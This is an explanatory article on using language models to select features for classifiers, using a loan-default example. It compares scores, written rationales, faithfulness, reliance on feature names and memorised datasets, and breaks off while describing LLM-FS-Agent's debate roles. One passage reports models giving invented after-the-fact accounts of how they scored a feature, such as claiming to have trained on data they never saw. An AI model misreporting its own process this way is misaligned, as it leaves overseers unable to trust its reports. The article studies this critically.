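# Written rationales in LLM feature selection: what they add to bare importance scores, and how to measure it

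## Feature selection, importance scores and written reasons

Feature selection is the choice of which input variables, or features, a predictive model may use. Before training, a person or a program picks a subset of the features recorded for past cases, and a classifier (a model that sorts cases into classes) then learns from that subset alone. Guyon and Elisseeff (2003), in *An Introduction to Variable and Feature Selection*, list three aims for it: better predictions, faster and cheaper predictors, and a better understanding of the process behind the data.

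Most selection methods compute an importance score for each feature from the data and keep the features that score highest. *LLM-Select* (Jeong, Lipton and Ravikumar, 2024) instead gives a large language model little more than the name of a feature and the outcome to predict. Its default prompt asks for a score between 0 and 1 and the reasoning behind it. Another system, LLM-FS-Agent, has several model roles debate the features. Whether written reasons make feature selection more interpretable than scores alone depends on what one wants to use the reasons for.

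Suppose a lender has records of 1,000 past loans, 200 of which ended in default. The records contain five features for each borrower: yearly income, monthly take-home pay, whether the borrower ever missed a payment on an earlier debt, years in the current job, and the weekday on which the application arrived. The lender wants a classifier that predicts default. In the terms used in *Feature Selection* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2016), take-home pay is redundant given income because the two correlate strongly, and the weekday is irrelevant if it doesn't help separate defaulters from other borrowers.

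### Filters, wrappers and embedded methods

Selection methods differ in how closely they involve the classifier. Filter methods leave it out entirely and score features from the data alone. A common filter score is mutual information, the amount by which knowledge of a feature $X$ reduces uncertainty about the outcome $Y$:

$$I(X;Y)=\sum_{x,y}P(x,y)\,\log\frac{P(x,y)}{P(x)\,P(y)}$$

Suppose 250 of the lender's borrowers had missed an earlier payment and half of them defaulted, compared with one in ten of the other 750. Without any features, the uncertainty about default is 0.72 bits. Knowing whether a borrower missed a payment reduces it to 0.60 bits on average, so this feature scores 0.12. If the default rate is the same on every weekday, the weekday scores 0.

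Scoring features one at a time ignores any overlap between them. Income and take-home pay would both score well, though the second adds almost nothing to the first. Some filters therefore subtract from each candidate's score its average mutual information with the features already chosen. Scoring features separately can also miss useful ones. Guyon and Elisseeff construct a case in which the class depends on whether two features differ. Each feature is useless alone, but together they separate the classes easily, so a filter that scores single features would discard both.

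Wrapper methods judge a subset of features by training the classifier on it and measuring how well it predicts. Five features have only 31 non-empty subsets, so the lender could try them all. Thirty features have more than a billion, so practical wrappers take shortcuts. One is recursive feature elimination, which Guyon, Weston and colleagues (2002) proposed in *Gene Selection for Cancer Classification using Support Vector Machines*. It trains a classifier on all features, ranks them (for a linear classifier, by the square of each weight), removes the weakest, and repeats with the rest. Retraining matters because the classifier may split the weight between similar features, such as income and take-home pay, making each look weaker than it is. Once one is removed, the other can receive the full weight. Guyon and colleagues caution that the features that survive longest are not necessarily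 the most relevant individually.

The boundary between wrapper and embedded methods is loose for recursive elimination. Jeong and colleagues list it as a wrapper, while Guyon and Elisseeff discuss it with the embedded methods. There is some justification for the latter, because recursive elimination uses the classifier's weights, whereas a pure wrapper uses only the classifier's performance.

Embedded methods select features in the course of training. The standard instance is the LASSO, from Tibshirani (1996), in *Regression Shrinkage and Selection via the Lasso*. It fits a model while charging a price for every unit of weight:

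$$\min_{\mathbf{w}}\;\text{loss}(\mathbf{w};\mathbf{X},\mathbf{y})+\alpha\sum_{i=1}^{d}|w_i|$$

Here $w_i$ is the weight on feature $i$, $d$ is the number of features, the loss measures how badly the model fits the data, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty makes some weights exactly zero, which removes the corresponding features from the model. When the features share a common scale and are uncorrelated, the LASSO moves every weight towards zero by the same amount, stopping at zero. With a shift of 0.2, weights of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 become 0.7, 0.3 and 0. Under the same conditions, ridge regression, an older method that penalises squared weights, multiplies every weight by the same factor, so the weights shrink but don't reach zero. When features are correlated, the LASSO tends to keep one of the group and drop the others, so take-home pay could get a weight of zero and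 still be related to default.

### Scores for a classifier that already exists

To measure permutation importance, the analyst takes a trained classifier, shuffles one column of the data, and checks how much worse the predictions become. Shuffling the income column, for example, gives each borrower somebody else's income. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, define the importance as the loss with the feature shuffled divided by the loss without shuffling. A value of 2 means that shuffling doubles the loss, and a value of 1 means that the classifier does not rely on the feature.

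That number applies to only one classifier. A second classifier, just as accurate, might use take-home pay where the first uses income. Statisticians call this the Rashomon effect. It means the lender can't give a single figure for the importance of income without specifying the classifier. Fisher and colleagues propose reporting a range instead, from the lowest to the highest reliance on a feature among all models in a class that predict nearly as well as a reference model.

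SHAP values, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, divide up a single prediction. The calculation begins with the average prediction, the best guess about a borrower of whom nothing is known. It then brings in that borrower's features one at a time and records how far each moves the prediction. Since the size of a step can depend on what came before it, the SHAP value is the average over all possible orders:

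$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[f_{S\cup\{i\}}(x)-f_S(x)\bigr]$$

Here $F$ is the full set of features, $S$ runs over the subsets that leave out feature $i$, and $f_S(x)$ is the expected prediction when only the features in $S$ are known. The fraction is the share of orderings of the features in which exactly those in $S$ come before $i$.

Suppose a toy classifier predicts a 40% risk of default for borrowers with both a low income and a missed payment, and 0 for everyone else. Half of all borrowers have a low income, half have missed a payment, and the two traits are independent, so the average prediction is 10%. For a borrower with both traits, adding income first raises the prediction from 10% to 20%, and adding the missed payment then raises it to 40%. In the reverse order, the missed payment adds 10 points and income adds 20. Each feature's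 score is the average of its two contributions, 15 points, and adding both scores to the 10% average gives the predicted 40%.

Lundberg and Lee show that, among methods that split a prediction into a sum of feature contributions, only SHAP meets a short list of conditions, including that the contributions add up to the prediction. To rank features for the classifier as a whole, analysts usually average the absolute SHAP values over many cases. Exact calculation quickly becomes impractical because the number of feature subsets doubles with every added feature. Common approximations treat the features as independent, which is a poor assumption for closely related features such as income and take-home pay.

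None of these scores measures how good the classifier is. Most comparisons of selection methods measure that with the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). The AUC is the chance that the classifier gives a randomly chosen borrower who defaulted a higher risk than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. Suppose two defaulters received risks of 0.7 and 0.4, and three repayers received 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. The classifier has five of the six possible pairs in the right order, so its AUC is 0.83; guessing would give 0.5. The AUC can be used to evaluate a choice of features but not the reasons given for it, because the same subset of features yields the same AUC with any rationale or none.

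### Two senses of "black box"

The LASSO ranks the loan features by a rule that can be written in one line, and anyone with the same data and the same $\alpha$ can rerun it and check the result. But the output is only a weight, perhaps 0.7 on missed payments, and a loan officer can't learn from it why missed payments should matter in terms of borrowers and debts. The method may well seem like a black box to that officer, even though every step can be inspected.

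A language model can produce a sentence that the officer understands at once, such as "a borrower who has missed payments before is more likely to struggle with a new loan". But nobody can follow the computation that led to that sentence, or to a score of 0.9 rather than 0.6, and the sentence does not reveal it. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plausible to Actionable* that a language model generates its explanation through the same process as its answer, without access to information about how the answer came about. They add that identical inputs can produce different outputs, and different explanations, from one run to the next. The LASSO has a procedure that people can follow, but it gives no explanation in terms of the subject matter. A claim that one method is "more interpretable" than the other is therefore hard to assess until it is clear whether it refers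 to following the procedure or to understanding the explanation.

Part of the confusion comes from failing to distinguish the selector (here the language model), the rationale it writes, and the classifier trained afterwards. In the basic set-up of LLM-Select, the selector receives names and descriptions but not the loan records. The classifier learns from the records and does not receive the rationale. A sentence on why missed payments matter could describe what influenced the selector, what the classifier does, or how borrowers behave, and the wording rarely makes clear which.

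### Four questions to put to a rationale

A rationale can be judged on at least four properties. It is faithful if it names what actually influenced the selector, and it agrees with the classifier if it matches what that classifier relies on. It may also be factually correct about lending and helpful to the person who reads it. A rationale can have almost any combination of these properties and lack the others.

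Suppose the language model scores missed payments at 0.9 and explains that past trouble with debt predicts future trouble. This is true of the lender's borrowers, and the classifier relies heavily on the feature. Then somebody reorders the features in the prompt and finds that whichever comes first gets 0.9. The rationale is correct and agrees with the classifier, but it is unfaithful because the feature's position in the list produced the score.

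Now suppose the LLM gives the weekday a score of 0.7 because, it writes, people in financial distress apply on Mondays. If that association did produce the score, the rationale is faithful. But the association doesn't hold for these borrowers, and the weekday will not help the classifier.

A correct reason can fail to match the classifier. Borrowers do repay loans out of income, for example, but a classifier that also has take-home pay available may give income no weight. The selector and the classifier can also disagree about the direction of a feature's effect. Both might rank years in job second, even though the selector writes that long service *raises* the risk of default and the classifier treats it as lowering the risk. Comparing the two rankings would not reveal this disagreement.

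A true rationale may still not help its reader. An experienced loan officer, for example, probably learns nothing from being told that missed payments are a bad sign. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) distinguish an explanation's quality as a text, such as its coherence, from its usefulness, which they take to be a measurable effect on the decisions people make with it.

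An explanation can help users without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, imagine a system that highlights words as the supposed grounds for its output. It highlights random content words when the output is right and random punctuation marks when the output is wrong. Users would soon trust the sensible-looking highlights more and make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the system reached its output.

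### Plausibility and faithfulness

That thought experiment depends on the distinction between plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the output. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) adds that an explanation can be plausible whether or not the model was right. Jacovi and Goldberg think blurring the two is dangerous. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation to be the actual basis for the prediction. They write that an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst case.

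Their argument implies two rules for testing. Human ratings cannot establish that an explanation is faithful, because people who could recognise the true process would not have needed the explanation. Comparing the explanation with one a person would have given for the right answer cannot establish this either, because a faithful account of a mistake has to reproduce the mistake. Ratings do measure plausibility, but the result depends on who is rating. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that a layperson may find technical vocabulary convincing where a doctor would spot the flaw.

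Faithfulness is harder to get at, because nobody can observe a model's decision process directly. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes the available tests as proxies that rest on different assumptions, so that their verdicts can vary across tasks and models. Jacovi and Goldberg trace the tests of their day back to three such assumptions:

- Two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way.
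- On similar inputs, a model makes similar decisions if and only if its reasoning is similar.
- Some parts of an input matter more than others, and each part contributes independently.

Herrewijnen and colleagues doubt that any of these holds for language models. Outputs vary between runs, a missing comma can change an answer, and a model may still give the same answer from stored knowledge after the tester deletes the relevant part of the input. The last objection seems especially relevant to feature selection, because a selector that sees only feature names is already working from stored knowledge. The prompt contains names, descriptions and instructions, but no loan records to delete.

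Jacovi and Goldberg's argument suggests that testing is still worthwhile. Any explanation simplifies the process it describes, so a determined critic can always find some input on which it fails, and simply calling it "unfaithful" tells us little. They propose asking how faithful an explanation is, for which model and task, and on which inputs. If the lender found that the rationales matched the scores for the financial features but not for the weekday, it would know to set aside the weekday rationales.

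## How a language model ranks features and what its scores depend on

LLM-Select offers three procedures for getting a choice of features out of a language model. In the first, LLM-Score, Jeong and colleagues prompt the model about one feature at a time. For the lender this means five prompts, each with the name of one feature and the outcome, default on a loan. If $c_j$ is the name of feature $j$, $c_y$ the name of the outcome and $\mathcal{M}$ the language model, the score is

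$$s_j=\mathcal{M}(\text{prompt}_{\text{score}}(c_j,c_y)),\qquad s_j\in[0,1]$$

The lender keeps the $k$ features with the highest scores. Each prompt mentions only the feature being scored, so income and take-home pay would probably both score high, as they would under a filter that scores features separately.

LLM-Rank puts all the names into one prompt and requests an ordered list:

$$(c_{1'},\dots,c_{d'})=\mathcal{M}(\text{prompt}_{\text{rank}}(c_1,\dots,c_d,c_y))$$

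Here the model could in principle rank take-home pay low because income is already on the list. But the prompt contains only a request to rank the features by importance, with no mention of redundancy.

LLM-Seq builds the subset in rounds. It begins with no features, and in round $t$ the model names the next one to add, given the set $S_{t-1}$ of features chosen so far:

$$c^{(t)}=\mathcal{M}(\text{prompt}_{\text{seq}}(c_{S_{t-1}},c_y))$$

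After each round, the researchers train a classifier on the current subset and measure it by cross-validation, training on four fifths of the training data, testing on the remaining fifth, and repeating until each fifth has been the test set. They put the result in the next prompt. Of the three procedures, only this one would give the selector any information from the lender's records, and that would be a single number per round. A poor early choice stays in the subset, so the final subset may not be the best of its size.

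### Accuracy of the selected subsets

Jeong and colleagues ran the procedures with GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and three sizes of Llama-2 on 14 small datasets, seven for classification and seven for regression, where the outcome is a number such as a house price. They compared the results with random selection and ten data-driven selectors, including the LASSO and recursive feature elimination. Each selector kept 10% of the features, then 20%, and so on up to all of them. They trained a logistic or linear regression on every subset and plotted its AUC or error on held-out cases. They used the area under that curve to summarize each selector's performance.

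By this measure, GPT-4's one-at-a-time scores beat random selection on all 14 datasets, but they beat the best of the ten data-driven selectors on only two. That is a strict standard, since the best selector differs between datasets and isn't known in advance. On the German credit data, with 1,000 bank clients and 20 features, the area was 0.756 for GPT-4's scores, 0.750 for the best data-driven selector and 0.697 for random selection. On another credit dataset, Give Me Some Credit, GPT-4 reached 0.750 and the best data-driven selector 0.789. Llama-2 was less dependable. Scores from its largest version did worse than random selection on a dataset about diabetes among Pima women (0.693 against 0.727).

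Four of the datasets appeared in 2023, after the training cutoffs of all five models, so the models cannot have seen them in training.

| Dataset | Best data-driven selector | GPT-4, scores | GPT-4, ranking | GPT-4, sequential | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian car prices (AUC, higher is better) | 0.920 | 0.887 | 0.900 | 0.902 | 0.786 |
| YouTube subscribers (AUC, higher is better) | 0.826 | 0.847 | 0.855 | 0.845 | 0.695 |
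| NBA points per game (error, lower is better) | 0.057 | 0.158 | 0.121 | 0.060 | 1.180 |
| New York ride pay (error, lower is better) | 1.537 | 1.976 | 2.098 | 1.704 | 3.156 |

On the YouTube data, GPT-4's scores did better than any data-driven selector. On the other three datasets, they closed 73% to 91% of the gap between random choice and the best data-driven selector, though GPT-4 had no access to the records. Sequential selection came closest on those three, as one would expect if feedback from the data helps.

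Jeong and colleagues then tested the selectors on seven datasets with about 3,000 columns each after preprocessing. On the four from the American Community Survey, GPT-4's scores gave the best average AUC. The other three came from intensive-care records that are not publicly available. On these, GPT-4 did about as well as HSIC-Lasso, a variant of the LASSO, and significantly better than random selection. The researchers assembled these three datasets by hand, so GPT-4's training text could not have contained copies of them.

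### The reasons LLM-Select already collects

The default prompt for LLM-Score, the scoring method in LLM-Select, asks for reasoning as well as a number, so each reply could contain a rationale much like those from newer systems that are promoted for providing them. Jeong and colleagues extracted and evaluated the numbers but did not examine the text, apart from asking some follow-up questions about one feature. A system such as LLM-FS-Agent adds a debate, but LLM-Select already asked for written reasons.

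LLM-Score's prompt requests reasoning, while LLM-Rank's forbids explanations and LLM-Seq's requests only the name of a feature. With GPT-4, all three procedures produced similar results on most datasets, which suggests that a strong model does not need to write out a reason to choose well. However, the procedures also differ in how many features they give the model at once, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of written reasoning. A better test would run LLM-Score with and without the request for reasoning.

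Jeong and colleagues tested something close to this. They added an example feature to the prompt with a score assigned by a person, and some versions also included the person's reasoning that led to the score. They tried six prompts, each with two ways of sampling the reply. No combination improved selection consistently across models, and some made it worse for GPT-3.5 and the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2. GPT-4's results barely changed, apart from a small benefit when the prompt described the dataset. The prompts contained only one example for each small dataset, so the result does not rule out a gain from more examples.

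Averaging scores also makes it harder to keep the rationale as a record. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 can answer the same prompt differently each time, so the researchers drew five replies per feature and averaged the scores. The average determines whether the feature stays, but no rationale was written for it, and the five rationales for the individual scores may disagree.

### The order of score and reason

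A language model produces its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the prompt and the tokens before it. If the score comes first, the probability of a whole reply splits as follows:

$$P(\text{score},\text{reason}\mid\text{prompt})=P(\text{score}\mid\text{prompt})\;P(\text{reason}\mid\text{prompt},\text{score})$$

The first factor does not contain the reason, so the reason cannot have helped to produce the score, although it might happen to describe what did. If the lender's software had cut the reply off after "0.9", the score would still have been 0.9.

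When the reason comes first, the joint probability of the reason and score factors as $P(\text{reason}\mid\text{prompt})\,P(\text{score}\mid\text{prompt},\text{reason})$, so the reason can influence the score. It may still have no influence, for instance if the name "missed payment" leads to a score of 0.9 whatever reason the model writes. Putting the reason first is therefore necessary, but not sufficient, for the written reason to have produced the score.

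LLM-Select's appendix is ambiguous about whether the models give their reasoning before or after the score. The format instructions list the reasoning first for every model. For the GPT models, however, they make only the score mandatory, and the user's prompt puts the score first, asking for "a score and reasoning". The printed replies all concern one feature, the number of times a patient has been pregnant, as a predictor of diabetes. In them, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 give the score first, while the Llama-2 models give the reasoning first. So the rationales from GPT-4, the paper's best selector, seem to be explanations after the fact, at least in the printed cases. The worked examples placed the reasoning before the score, so adding one may also have reversed the order of GPT-4's replies. If it did, the reversal brought little benefit.

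Many newer models generate reasoning before the visible reply, so a score at the start of the reply may follow pages of text that the user never sees. Conversely, a reason given before the score may only justify a number already reached in the hidden text. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Variable names provide priors*, collected this reasoning from five models. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3.5-397B returned all of it, but Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash returned only brief summaries that left out most of the text. For these three, we can learn very little from whether the score or the reason comes first in the visible reply. Ma and colleagues also caution that even a full trace records what a model writes when it reasons, which may differ from the computation behind an answer given without reasoning.

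Asking the model afterwards doesn't solve the problem either. Jeong and colleagues asked each model how it had calculated its score for the number of pregnancies. GPT-3.5, which had scored the feature 0.6, described starting at 0.5, adding 0.2 for medical knowledge, and dividing the resulting 0.7 by a "maximum possible score" of 0.7 to get 0.6, although the correct result is 1. The 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 described training a logistic regression and shuffling a column of data, although the prompt had contained no data. GPT-4 replied that it had performed no calculation, but when asked what notion of importance the score captured, it cited statistical analysis, then withdrew this when challenged. These later accounts describe procedures that never took place, although the original rationales about hormones and insulin resistance could well be true of diabetes.

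### LMPriors and LLM-Lasso

An earlier selector avoids the problem by writing no reasons. LMPriors, from Choi and colleagues (2022), asks GPT-3 whether a feature should be used to predict the outcome and looks at the probabilities of the next token being "Y" (yes) or "N" (no). It keeps feature $j$ if the difference passes a threshold $\tau$:

$$\log P(\text{Y}\mid\text{prompt}_j)-\log P(\text{N}\mid\text{prompt}_j)>\tau$$

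LMPriors takes its score directly from the model's output probabilities, whereas LLM-Select's "0.9" is generated text. The drawback is that providers of proprietary models often do not reveal token probabilities. OpenAI had also withdrawn the GPT-3 variant that LMPriors originally used, so LLM-Select rebuilt the method on the three Llama-2 models and compared it with the average of its own three procedures. Across 14 datasets and three models, LLM-Select's procedures did better in 22 comparisons and LMPriors in 20. LMPriors was thus about as accurate as the procedures that generate text, at least with these older models.

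Zhang, Sagan and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Lasso*, let the data decide how far to trust the language model. The model supplies a penalty factor $v_j$ for each feature, which one can think of as the inverse of its importance. The LASSO then charges a different price for each weight $w_j$:

$$\min_{\mathbf{w}}\;\text{loss}(\mathbf{w};\mathbf{X},\mathbf{y})+\alpha\sum_{j=1}^{d}v_j^{\,\eta}\,|w_j|$$

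The exponent $\eta$ can be any whole number from 0 to a set maximum, and cross-validation picks the value that predicts best. Suppose the language model's judgments imply an importance of 0.8 for missed payments and 0.2 for the weekday, which gives penalty factors of 1.25 and 5. A unit of weight on the weekday is then penalized four times as heavily as a unit on missed payments when $\eta=1$, and sixteen times as heavily when $\eta=2$. When $\eta=0$, both factors become 1 and the method reduces to the plain LASSO.

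Zhang and colleagues describe this as a guarantee that LLM-Lasso never performs worse than the plain LASSO. The argument applies to the cross-validation loss, because the plain LASSO is always one of the candidates compared. The selected candidate could still do somewhat worse on new borrowers.

The language model's penalty factors are suggestions, so its reasons for them may not explain the final selection. If cross-validation picks $\eta=0$, the penalty factors had no effect on the selection, however sensible the accompanying text. A lender who files the rationale would therefore need to file $\eta$ with it. GPT-4o also only makes suggestions in *An LLM-in-the-loop RL Framework for Bioinformatics Feature Selection* (2026), where it returns a score, an uncertainty flag and a short explanation for each feature but does not directly determine the final subset.

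### Names or data?

Jeong and colleagues tested how much LLM-Score depends on meaningful feature names by replacing them with labels such as "feature_1" and having GPT-4 score the features again. On 11 of the 14 datasets, the results were worse than random selection, though the researchers had expected them to be similar. On the German credit data, the area under the curve fell from 0.798 with the original names to 0.571 with the labels, compared with 0.697 for random selection.

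One could instead give the model some data. Li, Tan and Liu (2024), in *Exploring Large Language Models for Feature Selection*, compared the two approaches on ten datasets with four language models. Their text-based prompt describes the dataset and the feature. Their data-driven prompt contains $m$ pairs of values, each pairing the feature with the outcome for one case:

$$SP_i=\{(n_{f_i}^{\,j},\,n_y^{\,j})\},\qquad j=1,\dots,m$$

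For the lender, the text-based prompt would explain what a missed payment is, and the data-driven prompt would list 16 to 128 borrowers, each with a yes or no for the missed payment and another for default. The text-based prompt led to better predictions in almost every combination of model and task. For all four models, the data-driven prompt did worse on classification with 128 cases than with 64, which Li and colleagues attribute to the models' trouble with long inputs. On the full datasets, GPT-4 with the text-based prompt reached an average AUC of 0.783, within the range of three classical selectors (0.758 to 0.798).

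Those models had to find patterns by going through a list of numbers. Current models can write and run code but still make many mistakes. *SleuthBench* (2026) includes questions about how features contribute in tabular data. With Python alone, GPT-5.6 Sol answered 71.9% of them correctly, Claude Fable 5 45.3% and Claude Sonnet 5 18.8%. Adding a component called an "empirical layer" raised the average over six models from 41.9% to 68.0%. These questions do not ask models to select features, but they test the skill that data-driven selection requires.

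Memar, Wang and Agah (2026), in *When Do LLMs Help with Feature Selection?*, gave their language models both feature names and data, but summarized the data as the mean, spread, range and share of missing values for each numeric feature and the most common values for each categorical one. The prompts contained no individual records and nothing about how a feature relates to the outcome. The study covers 18 datasets with 11 to 100 features. Memar and colleagues used ten to train two selectors by reinforcement learning, starting from the language model Qwen2.5-7B. The reward was the downstream predictor's performance minus a small penalty for the share of features kept. They used two more datasets to choose a version of the first trained selector and the remaining six, three classification and three regression tasks, for evaluation.

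For every selector, they trained XGBoost, a tree-based predictor, on five random splits of the data. The table gives average AUC for classification and average $R^2$ for regression. An $R^2$ of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means no better than always predicting the average, and a negative value means worse than that.

| Selector | Features kept | AUC | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (all features) | 100% | 0.909 | 0.701 |
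| LASSO | 67% | 0.910 | 0.620 |
| mRMR, a filter that penalises overlap | 49% | 0.889 | 0.692 |
| XGBoost importance | 49% | 0.897 | 0.689 |
| Boruta, a wrapper around a random forest | 38% | 0.899 | 0.662 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 61% | 0.878 | 0.682 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 30% | 0.819 | 0.571 |
| Qwen2.5-7B with two examples | 32% | 0.823 | 0.573 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, first trained version | 33% | 0.799 | 0.596 |
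| Qwen2.5-7B, second trained version | 32% | 0.817 | 0.567 |

The classical selectors score higher than every 7B selector on both measures. But they kept more features and saw the full dataset, including the cases later used for evaluation. Memar and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with classical selectors that saw only the training data and kept about a third of the features. XGBoost importance now reached an AUC of 0.890 and mRMR an $R^2$ of 0.663, against 0.799 and 0.596 for the first trained selector. The classical methods won on all five splits for every dataset except one of the six, which covers the progression of Parkinson's disease. With only five splits per dataset, even winning all five cannot reach conventional statistical significance, so Memar and colleagues treat the differences as descriptive. Still, the gap in AUC is large, and the larger Llama model did much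 better than the small ones, which fits the pattern in LLM-Select.

Memar and colleagues' most informative experiment varied only the feature names. The untrained Qwen2.5-7B selected features with the original names, with anonymous labels, and with the original names shuffled so that every column had the wrong name. Each column kept its own summary statistics. They also kept the number of selected features the same in all three conditions, because changing the names can otherwise change how many features the model keeps.

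| Gain from the original names | Over anonymous labels | Over shuffled names |
|---|---|---|
| Regression ($R^2$) | +0.196 | +0.161 |
| Classification (AUC) | +0.016 | +0.008 |

Real names helped considerably on the regression tasks and hardly at all on classification. Compared with anonymous labels, they raised $R^2$ by 0.416 on the Parkinson's data, 0.141 on a dataset on student performance and 0.032 on house prices in Ames, Iowa. The Parkinson's data account for about 70% of the average gain. On the Ames data, anonymous labels did little harm, but misleading names lowered $R^2$ from 0.886 to 0.542.

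The Ames selections also show that the model was following feature names. The overlap between two selections is the number of features in both divided by the number in either. Between the original and shuffled conditions, the overlap was 0.363 for the names the model picked and zero for the columns behind them. The model kept picking many of the same names after they had moved to different data, even though the summary statistics in the prompt could have revealed the mismatch. If the lender's headers got mixed up in the same way, a selector like this might well keep recommending "missed payment", with the same rationale, when the column under that name held the weekday.

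It is less clear how far this generalises, because Memar and colleagues tested only one small model this way. They also hid the name of the outcome in all three conditions, so the model had to select features without knowing what they should predict. This probably understates how useful feature names are in practice. The test also lacks a comparison with a random selection of the same number of features, which would show whether the model extracted anything from the summary statistics in the anonymous condition.

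Shuffling the names may lower accuracy only because wrong names hurt, even if the correct names don't help. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) revisits results for TabLLM, which turns table rows into text for a language model to classify. On the German credit data, the original names scored 0.09 higher than altered names but 0.13 lower than a prompt with values only. The values-only prompt also lacked the surrounding sentence structure, so it is an imperfect reference. Memar and colleagues' design includes an anonymous condition to separate the benefit of correct names from the harm of wrong ones, and for regression it shows that correct names do help.

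Ma and colleagues ran a similar comparison with much newer models, but tested direct prediction instead of feature selection. On 20 scientific datasets, five models received example cases and predicted the outcome for a new one. With five examples, correct names raised the median $R^2$ by 0.343 over anonymous prompts. The gain fell to 0.234 when the researchers rescaled the values so that their magnitudes no longer suited the names. Shuffled names added only 0.046, and names from an unrelated field lowered the median by 0.063. With 100 examples, even correct names added only 0.04. An instruction to consider causal relationships between the features and the outcome added less than 0.001 with five examples. Similarly, LLM-Select found no consistent gain from worked reasoning.

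In ordinary datasets, the feature names and the data support the same predictions, so it's hard to tell which one a model is using. Ma and colleagues therefore built tasks in which the two could conflict. For example, how much a beam sags depends much more on its depth than on its width. They showed the models beams with equal depth and width, which couldn't reveal which dimension mattered more, and then asked about beams where the two differed. The predictions matched the roles the names implied, and tended to reverse when the researchers swapped the names. When they added examples that contradicted the names, the models shifted towards the examples at very different rates. On a scale where 0 means the names have no effect and 1 means the examples have none, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.04 and Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.81.

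Whether feature names or data drive a model's output thus depends on the model, how much data the prompt contains and how clear the pattern in the data is. LLM-Score's prompt contains no data, so a rationale for one of its scores may be informative about lending in general but contains no evidence about this lender's borrowers.

### Memorised datasets

Names can also raise accuracy when the model's training data includes analyses of the same dataset. Researchers and students have analysed the German credit, Adult income and Pima diabetes datasets for decades, and many of their write-ups list the most useful features. A language model trained on such text could reproduce the list without applying any broader knowledge of credit or medicine.

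According to *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models* (2026), Bordt and colleagues found in 2024 that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had memorised many popular tabular datasets word for word. The same critique examines five papers on language models for tables and finds that none checked for contamination, meaning overlap between the training text and the test data. In *Limited Reference, Reliable Generation* (2025), GPT-4o recovered the column names of a heart-disease dataset, including unusual spellings such as "ST_Slope". The ten datasets that Li and colleagues used also include a heart dataset.

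Word-for-word recall is a crude test, however. *When Large Language Models Know the Table* (Silvestri, Veglianti and colleagues, 2025) used multiple-choice questions instead. One kind hides some values in a real row and offers five ways to fill them in. The other shows five complete rows, only one of which occurs in the dataset. The researchers favoured rows with unusual combinations of values, which are harder to guess from general patterns. They counted a model as contaminated if it did significantly better than random guessing on the unaltered data. They also repeated the questions on altered copies, such as ones with anonymous column names and coded values, to see what kind of knowledge the model was using.

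Silvestri and colleagues tested eight public datasets. Four came out positive for contamination in most or all of the six models in their summary: Adult income, Titanic, iris and a dataset on credit-card default. Adult came out positive even though no model had produced a correct row in 250 attempts on the older word-for-word tests. The Pima diabetes data came out negative, but Silvestri and colleagues stress that their method can show contamination but cannot rule it out. They do not measure how much contamination inflates accuracy on prediction tasks or feature selection.

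Memorisation also complicates the experiments with altered names, because anonymous labels remove both a feature's meaning and the cue that would let a model recognise the dataset. *From Prompts to Trees* (2026) acknowledges that its masking experiment cannot rule out memorisation for this reason, and includes two datasets released after the newest model it tested. Memar and colleagues used six evaluation datasets that were new to their trained selectors but not necessarily to the underlying Qwen model. One of them is Adult income, which Silvestri and colleagues found contaminated in all three Qwen models they list. Memar and colleagues hid the dataset's title, but this may not help much if the column names identify the dataset.

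The strongest evidence that models do more than recall datasets comes from LLM-Select, where GPT-4 chose features well on four datasets from 2023 and on private hospital records, none of which it had seen. Ma and colleagues also found that, with five examples, their models beat standard machine-learning methods on all six datasets that postdate the models' training. A recent date doesn't fully rule out recall, since a 2023 table of car prices has columns similar to those in many older tables. But the model still needs at least some knowledge that carries over from one table to another.

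Memorisation can also distort comparisons between models. Silvestri and colleagues found stronger signs of contamination in larger models, so better recall may explain part of their advantage on public datasets. *Human-LLM Collaborative Feature Engineering for Tabular Data* (2026) reports that its best average AUC on 13 classification datasets rose from 87.1% with GPT-3.5 to 88.7% with GPT-5, though the task was to construct new features, not select existing ones. Because the models may have learned from public material about these datasets, the paper adds a private company dataset.

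When a language model scores a feature from recall, its written rationale may give a different reason for the score. Suppose a model scores checking-account status at 0.9 on the German credit data because hundreds of online tutorials rank it first. In its rationale, the model would most likely write that an account balance reflects a client's financial reserves. That may be true, and the feature may improve the classifier, so accuracy figures can't show that the score came from the tutorials.

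## Selection by debate between several model roles

A lender that files one rationale with each score has only one side of the argument. Bal-Ghaoui and Sabri (2025) add an opposing side in *LLM-FS-Agent*, which splits the scoring of a feature among four roles, each a language model with its own prompt. They regard both classical selection methods and single prompts as black boxes, and present the debate as a way to make feature selection transparent and auditable.

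### The four roles

| Role | Receives | Returns |
|---|---|---|
| Initiator | Task description, feature name | Initial score and reasoning |
| Refiner | Task, feature name, the Initiator's score and reasoning, statistics on the feature | Refined score and reasoning |
| Challenger | Task, feature name, the Initiator's score and reasoning | Its own score and one or two counterarguments |
| Judge | The scores and reasoning of the Refiner and the Challenger | Final score, two weights, a justification of the weights, final reasoning |

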